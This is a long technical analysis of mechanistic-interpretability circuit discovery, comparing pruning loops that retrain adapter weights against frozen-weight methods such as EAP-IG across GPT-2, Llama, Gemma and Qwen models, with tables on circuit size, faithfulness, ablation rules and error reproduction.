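| Trainable weights | No | About 1% to 2% of the model's size for C1, none for C0 |

The accuracy floor could have favoured C1, because an adapter that made the full model worse would also have lowered the floor. The adapted model scored lower than the original in 42 of 96 runs, but it scored higher in 24, and the median change was zero. When Senthil Kumar set the floor from the original model instead, all 96 condensed circuits still passed on the validation prompts and 91 passed on the reserved test prompts. The choice of reference model therefore doesn't explain the difference in size.

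The perplexity limit works against C1. C0's weights never change, so its perplexity can't rise and the limit never blocks a cut.

The extra training favours C1, and C0 gets no extra computation to match, though more computation would not necessarily help C0. Mueller and colleagues measured the exact effect of closing each edge instead of estimating it from gradients. This worked slightly better than EAP-IG for IOI in GPT-2 but far worse in a small Qwen model, perhaps because the method was so slow that they had to use fewer prompts. A more promising use of the computation would be to train C0's gates while keeping the weights fixed, as Edge Pruning does, but Senthil Kumar's comparison doesn't include such a run.

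### How much smaller the condensed circuits are

The main published baseline is EAP-IG, which scores the original model's edges once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On average, its circuits are 8.1 times larger than C1, and C1 is smaller in 30 of the 32 settings. The table shows how many times larger the frozen circuits are for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | EAP-IG against C1 | 95% interval | C0 against C1 | Runs where C1 is smaller than EAP-IG |
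|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7 | 8.0–32.9 | 22.7 | 24 of 24 |
| Agreement | 5.1 | 2.5–9.7 | 4.5 | 21 of 24 |
| Induction | 18.2 | 6.3–61.1 | 12.4 | 24 of 24 |
| Docstring | 2.7 | 1.1–6.7 | 2.4 | 19 of 24 |
| All four | 8.1 | 4.9–13.7 | 7.4 | 88 of 96 |

The interval for C0 over all four behaviours is 4.3 to 12.5. C0 differs from EAP-IG mainly in ranking the edges again after every cut. Without this re-ranking, EAP-IG's circuits are only about 9% larger than C0's on average (8.1 ÷ 7.4), and on IOI they are smaller. Nearly all of the reduction within this loop therefore comes from training the weights.

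These averages are geometric means, which suit ratios better than ordinary averages. If one circuit is four times smaller than its baseline and another is four times larger, the ratios are 4 and 0.25. Their ordinary average is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests a gain, while their geometric mean is 1. The choice matters here because a few ratios are very large, including one of 316 on induction. The ordinary average for EAP-IG is 29.6, but only 17 of the 96 runs reach it.

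The intervals treat the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, not the 96 runs, as independent, because the three seeds of each combination share a model and data. The intervals may still be too narrow, because the same eight models appear under every behaviour and three of them belong to the Qwen3 family.

The size of the original graph had little effect on the size of the condensed circuit. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2, but its induction circuit has 88 edges, compared with 160 in GPT-2's. The smallest circuits, for induction and docstring in Gemma 3-1B, each have three edges out of 3,537.

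Some circuits describe behaviours that the model performs badly. GPT-2's docstring circuit has 144 edges but gets only 44% of test prompts right, where guessing would give 25%. The MIB benchmark includes only combinations of model and task in which the model is at least 75% accurate (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). A similar rule here would exclude this circuit and about half of the agreement results.

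### The exceptions and the Gemma models

EAP-IG found the smaller circuit in two settings. On the docstring task in Qwen3-0.6B, it kept 798 edges and C1 kept 1,877. On the agreement task in GPT-2, EAP-IG kept 240 and C1 kept 453. Letting the weights change can't make the smallest possible circuit larger, so C1's loop must have stopped before reaching it.

Senthil Kumar blames the perplexity limit. The loop can reject a cut because healing raised perplexity, even if the cut would have passed without more healing. Testing each cut once before healing would probably avoid some of these rejections.

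The limit rarely affects the two Gemma models, and their circuits shrink the most. Without these models, the average reduction relative to EAP-IG falls from 8.1 to 5.8, and C1 is smaller in 22 of 24 settings. The average for the Gemma models alone therefore works out to about 22. Training also shrinks circuits in the other three families, where the average reduction for IOI and induction is 13.6 and C1 is smaller in all 12 settings. The reduction depends heavily on the model and the behaviour, so 8.1 is a poor guess for a new model.

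The result was similar at a different accuracy floor. Senthil Kumar repeated the comparison at 90% of each full model's accuracy and, for each run, chose the smallest frozen circuit that any baseline had found. C1 was still smaller in 88 of 96 runs, by a median factor of 5.2, though the factor was only 1.7 for docstring.

### Whether the frozen baseline is strong enough

C1's advantage shrinks as the frozen search improves. Closing edges in random order leaves circuits 103 times larger than C1. The factor falls to 18.4 with EAP, 10.6 with EAP-GP (a variant that adjusts the path between the two prompts to avoid saturation), and 8.1 with EAP-IG. A better frozen search might reduce it further.

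Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG generally did best on their benchmark, but several later methods match or beat it there. One, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averages the scores of several EAP variants with those of an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in the EAP formulas with a modified one called RelP and scores best on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1.

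Even a top score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method finds the smallest circuits. The score is the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, averaged over the whole range of circuit sizes. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. Sizes under 5% of the edges make up a twentieth of the size range, so a method that recovered nothing at those sizes would score only about 0.05 worse. C1 for IOI in GPT-2 is this small, with 2.8% of the edges.

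The most important missing baseline is a search that trains gates over fixed weights. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning could match ACDC on IOI with about 400 edges instead of 1,000. If training gates shrank C0's circuits by the same factor of 2.5, they would still be about nine times larger than C1's on IOI, but C1's size advantage on docstring would disappear. This is only a rough estimate, because Bhaskar and colleagues used a finer graph and trained gates don't always do better than other methods. Mueller and colleagues tested a gate-training method that was about as good as EAP-IG on IOI but clearly worse on multiple-choice questions.

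EAP-IG's reported sizes may also be slightly too large. Cutting the two graphs by 30% six and eight times leaves 240 and 798 edges, respectively, which suggests that Senthil Kumar tested EAP-IG's circuits only at sizes about 30% apart. The loop can make cuts as small as 5%. The coarser spacing could inflate the ratio for EAP-IG by a factor of up to 1.4, but it doesn't affect the comparison with C0.

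### Fine-tuning first, or healing without cuts

To test whether extra training without the loop would make circuits as small, Senthil Kumar fine-tuned each model on the right answers with an ordinary adapter and then searched it with EAP-IG. The resulting circuits were about half the size of those in the original models, but still 4.7 times larger than C1. C1 was smaller in 28 of 32 settings.

Fine-tuning therefore accounts for part of the reduction. It also raised perplexity on the 320 general prompts by 37%, far above the 5% the loop allows. But this control changes two things at once. It trains on answers instead of the original model's outputs, and it doesn't cut any edges during training.

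Another control kept the original model's outputs as the target and left every edge open. Senthil Kumar measured the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of edges that share most of the attribution. For IOI in GPT-2, the ratio went from 50.7 to 50.5, and the median over all runs fell by 1%. Senthil Kumar concludes that healing shrinks circuits only when combined with pruning.

That result was almost guaranteed because the adapter starts with no effect. With every edge open, the adapted model already matches the original exactly, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. Rounding errors may explain the few runs in which the ratio changed noticeably. The control confirms that this healing loss does nothing by itself, but it doesn't show that pruning is the only way to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges.

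### Reaching the same size by a shorter route

The loop usually needs many rounds. To see whether the rounds matter, Senthil Kumar tested three simpler procedures, each with C1's final edge count and up to 2,000 healing steps per cut. The first procedure makes five cuts and ranks the edges again each time. The second ranks them once and makes a single cut. The third keeps a random set of edges. None had to meet the perplexity limit. The table gives median accuracy from one seed, grouped by the size of the final circuit.

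| Procedure | Up to 16 edges | 17–200 edges | Over 200 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop (C1) | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| Five cuts | 0.450 | 0.780 | 0.977 |
| One cut | 0.026 | 0.533 | 0.823 |
| Random edges | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.479 |

Gradual pruning is essential for the smallest circuits, probably because there is less damage to heal at once. Above 200 edges, pruning in five cuts works just as well.

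The random sets never match C1. Prasanna and colleagues found that random parts of BERT often learn a task when retrained, but their parts were much larger, and they retrained all the weights in them on the right answers. A random set of 16 edges will also rarely contain a path from the embedding to the logits. Without one, the circuit's output can't depend on the original prompt, however long the adapter trains. Random sets that always include such a path would be a fairer control.

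Ranking the edges also affects circuit size in the full loop. With healing but edges cut in random order, the circuits were a median of 50 times larger than C1, and for IOI in GPT-2, 1,484 of the 2,041 edges remained. When the loop tried to cut the highest-ranked edges first, every cut failed.

### What the adapter changes

To test whether an adapter simplifies the whole model or only the target behaviour, Senthil Kumar condensed each of four behaviours in turn and used EAP-IG to search the adapted model for all four. Circuits for the target behaviour were a median of 16 times smaller than in the original model for IOI, 8 times for induction, 4 for agreement and 2 for docstring. The median for the other behaviours never changed, although some individual circuits shrank.

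In another test, Senthil Kumar swapped each attention head that feeds the logits in the finished circuit for another head from the same layer. Accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits. This shows that the finished circuits depend on particular heads, but other heads might have worked if the adapter had been trained with them instead. A stronger test would heal the circuit again after the swap.

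Senthil Kumar also closed every edge and found that the adapter could not do the tasks by itself. But the network then receives only the altered prompt, so no adapter could recover the answer to the original prompt. The test can't measure how much of the computation the adapter does inside the heads and MLPs that remain.

### Training the gates and the adapter together

The strongest competitor to the loop trains the gates and the adapter at the same time. Senthil Kumar ran it for 3,000 steps with a penalty on the number of open gates, then chose the smallest circuit that met the accuracy floor and the perplexity limit. This method produced a valid circuit in 12 of the 32 settings, and in five of these the circuit was smaller than C1.

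| Behaviour | Model | Edges, joint training | Edges, C1 | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 | 5 | 58 | 2 of 16 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2-1B | 22 | 18 | 2 of 5 |
| IOI | Gemma 3-1B | 3 | 12 | 3 of 5 |
| IOI | Gemma 3-4B | 3 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2-1B | 21 | 263 | 2 of 16 |
| Agreement | Gemma 3-1B | 674 | 125 | 1 of 5 |
| Agreement | Qwen3-1.7B | 104 | 205 | 3 of 5 |
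| Agreement | Qwen3-4B | 633 | 190 | 1 of 5 |
| Induction | Gemma 3-1B | 213 | 3 | 2 of 16 |
| Induction | Gemma 3-4B | 167 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Docstring | Gemma 3-1B | 128 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Docstring | Gemma 3-4B | 47 | 7 | 3 of 5 |

The loop looks much more reliable than joint training because it returned a valid circuit in every setting. This is partly because the loop can always return the last circuit that passed, while joint training has no such fallback.

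Joint training also had limited tuning. Senthil Kumar tried 16 configurations, with different weights on sparsity and on preserving general ability, in each of four settings, and only five in each of the other 28. Three of the four settings gave a valid circuit, including the two largest wins over C1, compared with nine of the 28. Gao and colleagues used 256 pruning runs for each model and task. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that more tuning would probably have found more valid circuits, and perhaps smaller ones. But joint training had the advantage of a configuration chosen separately for each setting, while C1's was fixed.

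The five-edge circuit for IOI in GPT-2 shows that C1 can be far from the smallest circuit that meets the limits, so 7.4 measures what training adds to one greedy loop, not to circuit search in general. Training the same gates with the adapter switched off would give a second estimate. If the circuits found this way were also much smaller than C0, part of the advantage of joint training would come from the better search.

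### Testing every subset

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers usually claim only that a circuit is sufficient, not that it is the smallest one. The stronger claim can be tested when a circuit has few edges, because every subset of them can be checked. Of the 96 runs, 19 ended with 13 edges or fewer, and Senthil Kumar tested all 5,952 subsets of these circuits on 200 test prompts.

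Eleven of the 19 circuits had no smaller faithful subset. Seven of the other eight had one to three removable edges, and the eighth had 12 edges, of which 3 were enough. All six induction circuits were minimal, compared with three of six for docstring and two of seven for IOI. No agreement circuit was small enough to test. The frozen circuits of matching accuracy were also too large to test, with at least 68 edges each.

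The reported sizes imply that 17 of the 19 circuits come from the Gemma models and the other two from Llama 3.2-3B, so the result provides almost no evidence about GPT-2 or Qwen3. The test also keeps the adapter fixed and considers only edges already in the circuit, so a different set of edges, or the same set after more healing, could still give a smaller circuit.

For larger circuits, Senthil Kumar closed one edge at a time and counted the edges whose closure lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. The median share of such edges was 100% in circuits of up to eight edges. Across all circuits, it was 15% for IOI, 12% for induction, 4% for agreement and 3% for docstring. The larger circuits probably contain edges they don't need, although some edges may matter only together. Tests of pairs support that possibility. Every circuit tested had at least one pair for which closing both edges had a clearly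 different effect from the sum of closing each alone.

### How three edges can be enough for induction

In Gemma 3-1B, the condensed circuit for induction had three edges with every seed and gave the right word on 90% of test prompts. The task seems to need more than three edges, because the model has to find where the last word appeared earlier, look at the word that followed it and copy that word to the output.

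The ablation rule suggests an explanation, though this is only an inference. Suppose the pair "A B" appears four times in a prompt, followed by a final "A". The altered prompt replaces every B with C and leaves the other words unchanged, so "A" repeats in the same places and the word to copy is in the same position in both prompts. The closed edges still carry this information, and an attention head could use it to find the right position. The open edges would only need to carry the word's identity, B, to the head and pass the result to the output.

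A three-edge chain would do this if it ran from the embedding to an early MLP, from that MLP to an attention layer, and from a head in that layer to the logits. This fits the reported detail that exactly one of the three edges connects a head to the logits. It also fits the reported count of five nodes, if the attention layer's input and the head's output count as separate nodes. The chain resembles the three-edge IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found.

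Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a tiny compiled transformer that computes the fraction of x's so far. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, but not when closed edges carry activations from another prompt, because those activations contain the same position information. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the parts that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that recognise a question about a political leader.

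Both C0 and C1 get this help from closed edges, so it doesn't directly favour either one. But the closed edges carry these activations while healing trains the adapter, so C1 may learn to depend on them more. Senthil Kumar reports that some docstring circuits fail completely under mean ablation, including a 64-edge circuit in Gemma 3-1B, and that frozen circuits of similar sparsity are also sensitive to the switch. A direct test for induction would use altered prompts with no repeated pair. If the closed edges had been supplying information about where the head should attend, the three-edge circuit should fail on these prompts, and a new search should need more edges.

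## Whether the smaller circuit still describes the original model

C1 is part of an adapted model, and its accuracy had to stay close to that model's after every cut. To learn about the original network from C1, we also need to know whether it gives the same answers as the original and computes them in the same way. The most detailed evidence comes from the IOI task in GPT-2, because Wang and colleagues published a circuit for that task that C1 can be compared with.

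### Matching the original's outputs

The score depends heavily on which model the circuit is compared with. Across all 96 runs, Senthil Kumar reports a median KL divergence of 0.088 between C1 and the adapted model, and 0.215 between C1 and the original. For IOI in GPT-2, the figures are 0.025 and 0.056.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the original model gives one of them a probability of 90%. A circuit that gives the same token 77% has a divergence of about 0.056. At 61% the divergence is about 0.215, and at 42% it is about 0.5.

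C1 also chooses the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. High agreement is less impressive when both models are accurate, because they have little room to disagree. On IOI, the original models get a median of 99.6% of prompts right and the condensed circuits 97.8%. Two models with those scores can give different answers on at most 2.6% of prompts, however differently they work. The comparison is more informative for subject–verb agreement, where the originals are right only about 76% of the time. In earlier runs on a coarser graph that treated each attention layer as a single component, the circuits for that behaviour matched the original's choice on 74% to 95% of prompts.

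For IOI in GPT-2, the frozen circuit with the same accuracy as C1 has 256 edges and a divergence of 0.50 from the original, about nine times C1's. But healing minimises this divergence, and the frozen circuit had no comparable training, so the result mainly shows that the training worked and carried over to new prompts. Edge Pruning, which trains gates to lower the same divergence, reached 0.20 on IOI with fixed weights and about 1,100 edges of the finer graph. The prompts and graphs differ, but a frozen search with that objective might bring the divergence much closer to C1's.

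### Where the edges rank in the original

If training had moved the behaviour to different edges, C1 would contain edges that did little in the original model. To check this, Senthil Kumar ranked the original model's edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest frozen circuit that met the accuracy floor. In the median setting, this circuit contained every edge of C1, whereas it would have contained about 8% of a random set of edges as large as C1.

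The overlap is lowest in the two settings where C1 is the larger circuit, because the smaller frozen circuit can contain only part of C1. For agreement in GPT-2, one seed gave a C1 of 595 edges and a frozen circuit of 343, so at most 58% of C1 could lie inside the frozen circuit, and 57% did. For docstring in Qwen3-0.6B, the maximum was 40% and the measured share was 39%. In both cases, nearly the whole frozen circuit lies inside C1.

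This is far more overlap than the 40% to 50% of top heads that Draye and colleagues found after making attention sparse. But C1 and the frozen circuit are not independent. Both searches rank edges by integrated gradients, and the first cut in C1's loop uses scores from the original weights because the adapter has no effect yet. An edge ranked in the lowest 30% at that point can't appear in C1 unless the loop rejects the cut. Ranking the original model's edges by another method, such as closing each one in turn, would be a more independent test.

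The loop selected C1 from edges that already ranked fairly high in the original ranking, but it did not simply take the top ones. The median share of the ranking needed to include every edge in C1 is 13%. In GPT-2 that would be about 265 edges, while C1 for IOI has 58. Other selections might also have worked, since Chen and colleagues found very different circuits for one behaviour even with fixed weights.

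The three seeds produced similar circuits. When Senthil Kumar compared circuits from different seeds, the larger one contained 89% to 95% of the smaller one's edges, depending on the behaviour. In the three-edge network from earlier, training could strengthen either the first edge or the third, but the seeds here don't seem to have split between alternatives in that way. However, they share their training prompts and starting weights, so their agreement shows that the procedure is stable but doesn't rule out other possible results.

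Even complete overlap would not show that the edges do the same thing in both models. The adapter changes weights inside the heads and MLPs that an edge connects, so an edge can remain but carry different information.

### The heads in the IOI circuit

The published IOI circuit has 26 heads with known roles, so it can be used to check what heads do as well as where they are. The table gives medians over three seeds.

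| | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 |
| Heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a published role | 17 | 25 |
| Heads without one | 7 | 36 |
| Published heads left out | 9 | 1 |

GPT-2 has 144 heads, so 24 random heads would include about four of the published ones, and 61 would include about eleven. Both circuits do much better than chance, and C1 is the more selective. Its smaller size probably explains some of the difference, because any ranking with the published heads near the top looks more selective when it is cut off sooner. Comparing C1 with the 24 highest-ranked heads of the frozen circuit would be fairer. Senthil Kumar reports a related test in which the 20 highest-ranked heads in C1 get 94% of prompts right, while the frozen circuit's top 20 do no better than guessing and it needs 60 to match C1's accuracy.

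C1 keeps all three name movers but leaves out three of the eight backup name movers, which do little until the name movers fail. It also leaves out both previous-token heads, which is more surprising because, in the published account, the induction heads rely on information that the previous-token heads write at the token after the first "John".

The ablation rule may explain this. The altered prompt changes only the second "John", and a token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every activation in the first clause is identical on the two prompts. The mark that the previous-token heads leave after the first "John" is therefore the same whether an edge is open or closed, so C1 can do without those heads.

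If so, we can't tell from the two heads' absence in the smaller circuit whether the original model needs them. The circuit found with fixed weights keeps both, perhaps for something they do later in the sentence, where the prompts differ. Repeating the search that changes the weights, using altered prompts that change all the names, would show whether the heads reappear.

### Following the published algorithm

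A circuit can contain the right heads even if they don't work together as Wang and colleagues described. Senthil Kumar tested this by replacing the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers with the signal from another prompt. If the published account is right, the answer should flip predictably.

The table shows how often it did across 200 pairs of prompts for each of three seeds. The first row shows the result of replacing the name movers' own output instead, and the last shows the result of replacing the output of heads with no published role.

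| Signal replaced | C1 | Frozen circuit | Unmodified GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers to the logits | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| S-inhibition heads to the name movers | 93.0% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| Heads with no published role | 3% | 4% | 1% |

C1 follows the published algorithm most often, and much more often than GPT-2, which scores 64.5%. A circuit that described GPT-2 accurately would score about the same as GPT-2. If all three were tested on the same pairs, C1 must have responded differently from GPT-2 on at least 28.5% of them, and the frozen circuit on at least 9%. By this measure, the frozen circuit is closer to the original.

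The full model probably has other routes for the same information. When the S-inhibition signal is replaced, these routes still carry the old information, and they seem to determine the answer on about a third of the pairs. C1 has lost most of those routes, so less information conflicts with the replaced signal. The high score is good evidence that the published algorithm can do the task almost alone once training has adjusted the weights. It is also evidence that C1 leaves out something that affects GPT-2's answers.

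Circuit size alone could produce part of this effect, so Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit to the same number of edges as C1. With two of the three seeds, the smaller circuit could no longer do the task. With the third, it got 88.5% of prompts right and followed the algorithm on 84.5% of pairs, against 96.5% for C1. (C1 scored 91.0% to 94.5% in the main test, so the two tests may differ in some detail.) This result comes from only one seed, but it fits a consistent pattern. With the weights fixed, the score on pairs rises from 64.5% for the full graph to 73.5% for 256 edges and 84.5% for the smallest circuit. Removing edges therefore seems to account for roughly half of C1's lead over the 256-edge frozen circuit, and training for the rest.

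A better test of fidelity would compare C1's answers with GPT-2's on each pair. If C1 describes GPT-2's mechanism, C1's answer should flip on the same pairs as GPT-2's and on no others.

### Predicting the original's mistakes

A model's errors are a useful test because many computations can produce the right answer, while a particular mistake is harder to match by accident. Senthil Kumar used each circuit's margin, the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, to predict which prompts the original model would get wrong. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the circuit gives a lower margin to a prompt the original model gets wrong than to one the original model gets right. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

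Only 11 settings were suitable, all on agreement or induction. IOI was unsuitable because the original models make too few errors on it, and docstring because it has several wrong answers instead of a single one to compare with. The first row below gives the reported medians. The second gives the medians recalculated without four settings in which the frozen search had to keep the whole graph.

| | C1 | Frozen, same number of edges | Frozen, full size |
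|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 settings | 0.894 | 0.645 | 0.981 |
| 7 settings where the frozen circuit is smaller than the model | 0.829 | 0.675 | 0.931 |

At equal size, C1 predicts errors better than the frozen circuit in 10 of the 11 settings, by less than 0.001 in one of them. But the frozen circuit often no longer works at that size. On induction in Gemma 3-4B, a frozen circuit with four edges, the same number as C1, scores 0.333, which is worse than guessing. The comparison shows that small circuits predict errors better with training than without it, which is useful if size is the main constraint.

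The full-size frozen circuit is the relevant comparison for C1 if the goal is to describe the original model. It scores 1.000 in four settings only because it is the entire original model there, and errors are measured against that model's own margin. In the other seven settings it still scores higher than C1 every time, with between 1.3 and 500 times as many edges. The difference can be small. On induction in Llama 3.2-1B, the frozen circuit scores 0.907 with 600 edges, and C1 scores 0.898 with 104, about a sixth as many.

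AUROC is also a lenient test. A circuit can score well by being less confident on the prompts that the original model gets wrong, even if the circuit gets all of them right. Some prompts are hard for almost any model, so a circuit can be less confident on them without using the same mechanism as the original.

### Circuits that leave out the errors

A stricter test is whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the original model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) applied this test to circuits with fixed weights by measuring agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. The table gives the share of the model's answers that each circuit reproduced.

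| Circuit | Size | Right answers, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Right answers, interchange | Errors, interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

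The published circuit keeps about 96% of the model's average logit difference under mean ablation, by the paper's normalised score. However, it fails to reproduce five out of six of the model's errors, and because there are only two possible answers, it gives the right answer in those cases. Overall agreement does not show this difference, because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts.

Edge Pruning trains its search to match the model's whole output distribution, yet it reproduces the fewest errors under both rules. Circuits miss errors partly because errors are rare. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 was wrong on 38% of the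 prompts used for the search, and a circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced only 54.4% of the errors, compared with 80.3% of the right answers.

Errors also tend to have small margins, so any small disturbance could reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that had a similarly small margin. For the published IOI circuit under mean ablation, the pairing hardly changed the result. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG under interchange ablation, the gap between the two rates shrank by more than half, with 73.4% of the paired right answers and 51.8% of the errors reproduced.

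The published circuit reproduced 14.2% of the original model's errors on a new test set. Restoring 63 pairs of head and token position, found by searching for what the circuit was missing, raised this to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reached 41.3% at best. A simple bias towards the repeated name, set to lose the same number of right answers as the restored pairs, reached 20.4%.

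The restored heads carry information that the published algorithm does not include, some of it from the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 prompts whose errors the larger circuit had newly reproduced and replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would read from "snack". In a sentence with "gave a bone to", for instance, the heads would get the information for "gave a snack to". The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to disturb the signal about which name repeats, and a circuit that contains only the steps needed for the right answer cannot reproduce the resulting errors.

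### How many errors a condensed circuit keeps

C1 has fewer edges than most frozen circuits, so it might reproduce even fewer of the original model's errors, but healing trains it on the original's outputs, including its mistakes. Senthil Kumar doesn't report exact agreement on errors, but the runs on the coarser graph give enough information to estimate it for subject–verb agreement, which has only two possible answers.

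Take Llama 3.2-1B. The original is wrong on about 35% of prompts, the 12-edge circuit is wrong on 21%, and the two give different answers on 24%. Each disagreement is a prompt that exactly one of them gets wrong, so the errors they have in common make up

(35% + 21% − 24%) / 2 = 16% of prompts

The circuit therefore reproduces 16 of every 35 errors, or 46%. The same calculation gives 52% to 84% for the other seven models, with GPT-2 the highest. On prompts that the original models get right, the circuits agree with them 73% to 99% of the time. These are rough estimates, because the original models' error rates come from the later experiments and the coarser circuits are not the ones in the main results.

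Healing seems to preserve a good share of the errors, but far from all of them. The estimates can't be compared with the IOI figures from Zhang and colleagues, because errors on agreement are far more common and so affect the training loss much more.

In the Llama example, the circuit is also 14 percentage points more accurate than the model it is supposed to describe. Senthil Kumar suggests that closing edges can remove distracting pathways and so widen the right answer's margin. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the singular "cabinet" pulls the model towards "is". Zhang and colleagues found much the same for IOI, and the parts that a task circuit leaves out often cause the model's errors.

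### Changing the ablation rule

Even a docstring circuit with 512 edges can fail under mean ablation. One in Llama 3.2-3B gets every prompt wrong, while one of the same size in Llama 3.2-1B still gets 92% right. Circuits found with frozen weights that still work under a different ablation rule generally keep most of the graph. The weakness is therefore associated with sparsity and isn't by itself evidence against training the weights.

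The choice of ablation limits what either kind of circuit can explain. Miller and colleagues warned about this choice, and later results on fixed weights support their warning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, switching from mean to interchange ablation lowered the published IOI circuit's share of the logit difference from 96% to 64%. A hand-made circuit for the docstring task went from reproducing 77% of the model's correct answers to 47%.

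The same is true of larger models. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits by many methods and scores each circuit in several ways. They ran EAP-IG on six model families. The scores below are for IOI, where 1 means the circuit recovers the model's full logit difference and 0 means it does no better than the model on altered prompts.

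| Model | Closed parts carry altered activations | Closed parts carry zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All six searches succeeded by the measure in the first column, but the one on Gemma mostly failed by the measure in the second. The problem is not confined to circuits of a few dozen edges, since the search keeps 70% of the components at this setting (371 of 528 in Llama 3.2-1B).

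The two rules can also lead to opposite conclusions about a behaviour. Seth and colleagues searched a Qwen model for a circuit that refuses harmful requests. With altered activations in the closed parts, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. With zeros in those parts, the circuit leaned more strongly towards complying with harmful requests than the full model leaned towards complying with harmless ones. Someone who used the first score to decide which parts to protect in a smaller version of the model could be badly mistaken.

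Healing could make C1 more sensitive to the choice of ablation rule than a frozen circuit is, but Senthil Kumar compares the two under a change of rule only in general terms, so it isn't clear whether it does. Healing under several ablation rules in turn could reduce the sensitivity.

### Changes outside the circuit

The adapter also changes the model's predictions on text unrelated to the target behaviour. With all edges open, the adapted models' predictions on WikiText-2 differ from the originals' by a median KL divergence of about 0.26 per token. That is slightly more than the 0.215 between C1, which has lost most of its edges, and the original model on the target prompts. This is consistent with the worse scores on WikiText-2 and LAMBADA mentioned earlier.

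These changes show that healing does more than strengthen a few existing connections, but they don't make C1 wrong about the target behaviour. The updates reach every layer, though unevenly. In the four adapters that Senthil Kumar measured, the quarter of the layers with the largest updates accounted for 38% to 61% of the total squared size of the updates.

Switching off the adapter and running C1's 58 edges with GPT-2's original weights would help measure how much C1 depends on these updates, and would take little compute. Any accuracy that remained would come from the original computation, and the drop in accuracy would show how much depends on the new weights. Senthil Kumar doesn't report this test. The closest result is that a frozen circuit of the same size failed with two of three seeds, but that circuit had different edges.

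### Whether faithful circuits are more useful

People also want circuits to help with practical work on the original model, such as choosing which parts to remove, compress or retrain. A circuit that scores well on faithfulness should help with this. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2-3B with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They ranked the model's attention heads and MLPs with several methods, removed the lowest-ranked 30% under each method, and measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

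| Ranking method | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Taylor (gradient estimate of the effect on the loss) | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit (trained mask) | 98.6% |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% |
| EAP | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% |
| Random | 51.9% |
| CD-T (traces contributions forward without gradients) | 50.2% |

The original accuracy was 75.5%, so a model that keeps half of it scores about 38%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. EAP-IG, which Senthil Kumar uses as the main fixed-weight baseline, was barely better than removing parts at random. Across ten ranking methods, faithfulness measured with altered activations had a correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy kept after pruning, so the more faithful rankings tended to be worse guides to pruning.

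Part of the reason may be that pruning sets the removed parts to zero, while this faithfulness score is measured with those parts filled with activations from a similar prompt. A ranking can score well if the parts ranked low still supply context during the test. The results for quantization, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely, are consistent with this explanation. The accuracy kept after quantization had a correlation of 0.73 with faithfulness under ablation, but only 0.23 with faithfulness under altered activations, and the weaker correlation could easily be chance.

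The choice of which parts to fine-tune made no measurable difference. Seth and colleagues trained only the highest-ranked 30% of parts and compared this with training a random 30%. Over 16 combinations of model and ranking method, the average difference in accuracy was −0.001. Chen, Chen and colleagues had found much the same on arithmetic.

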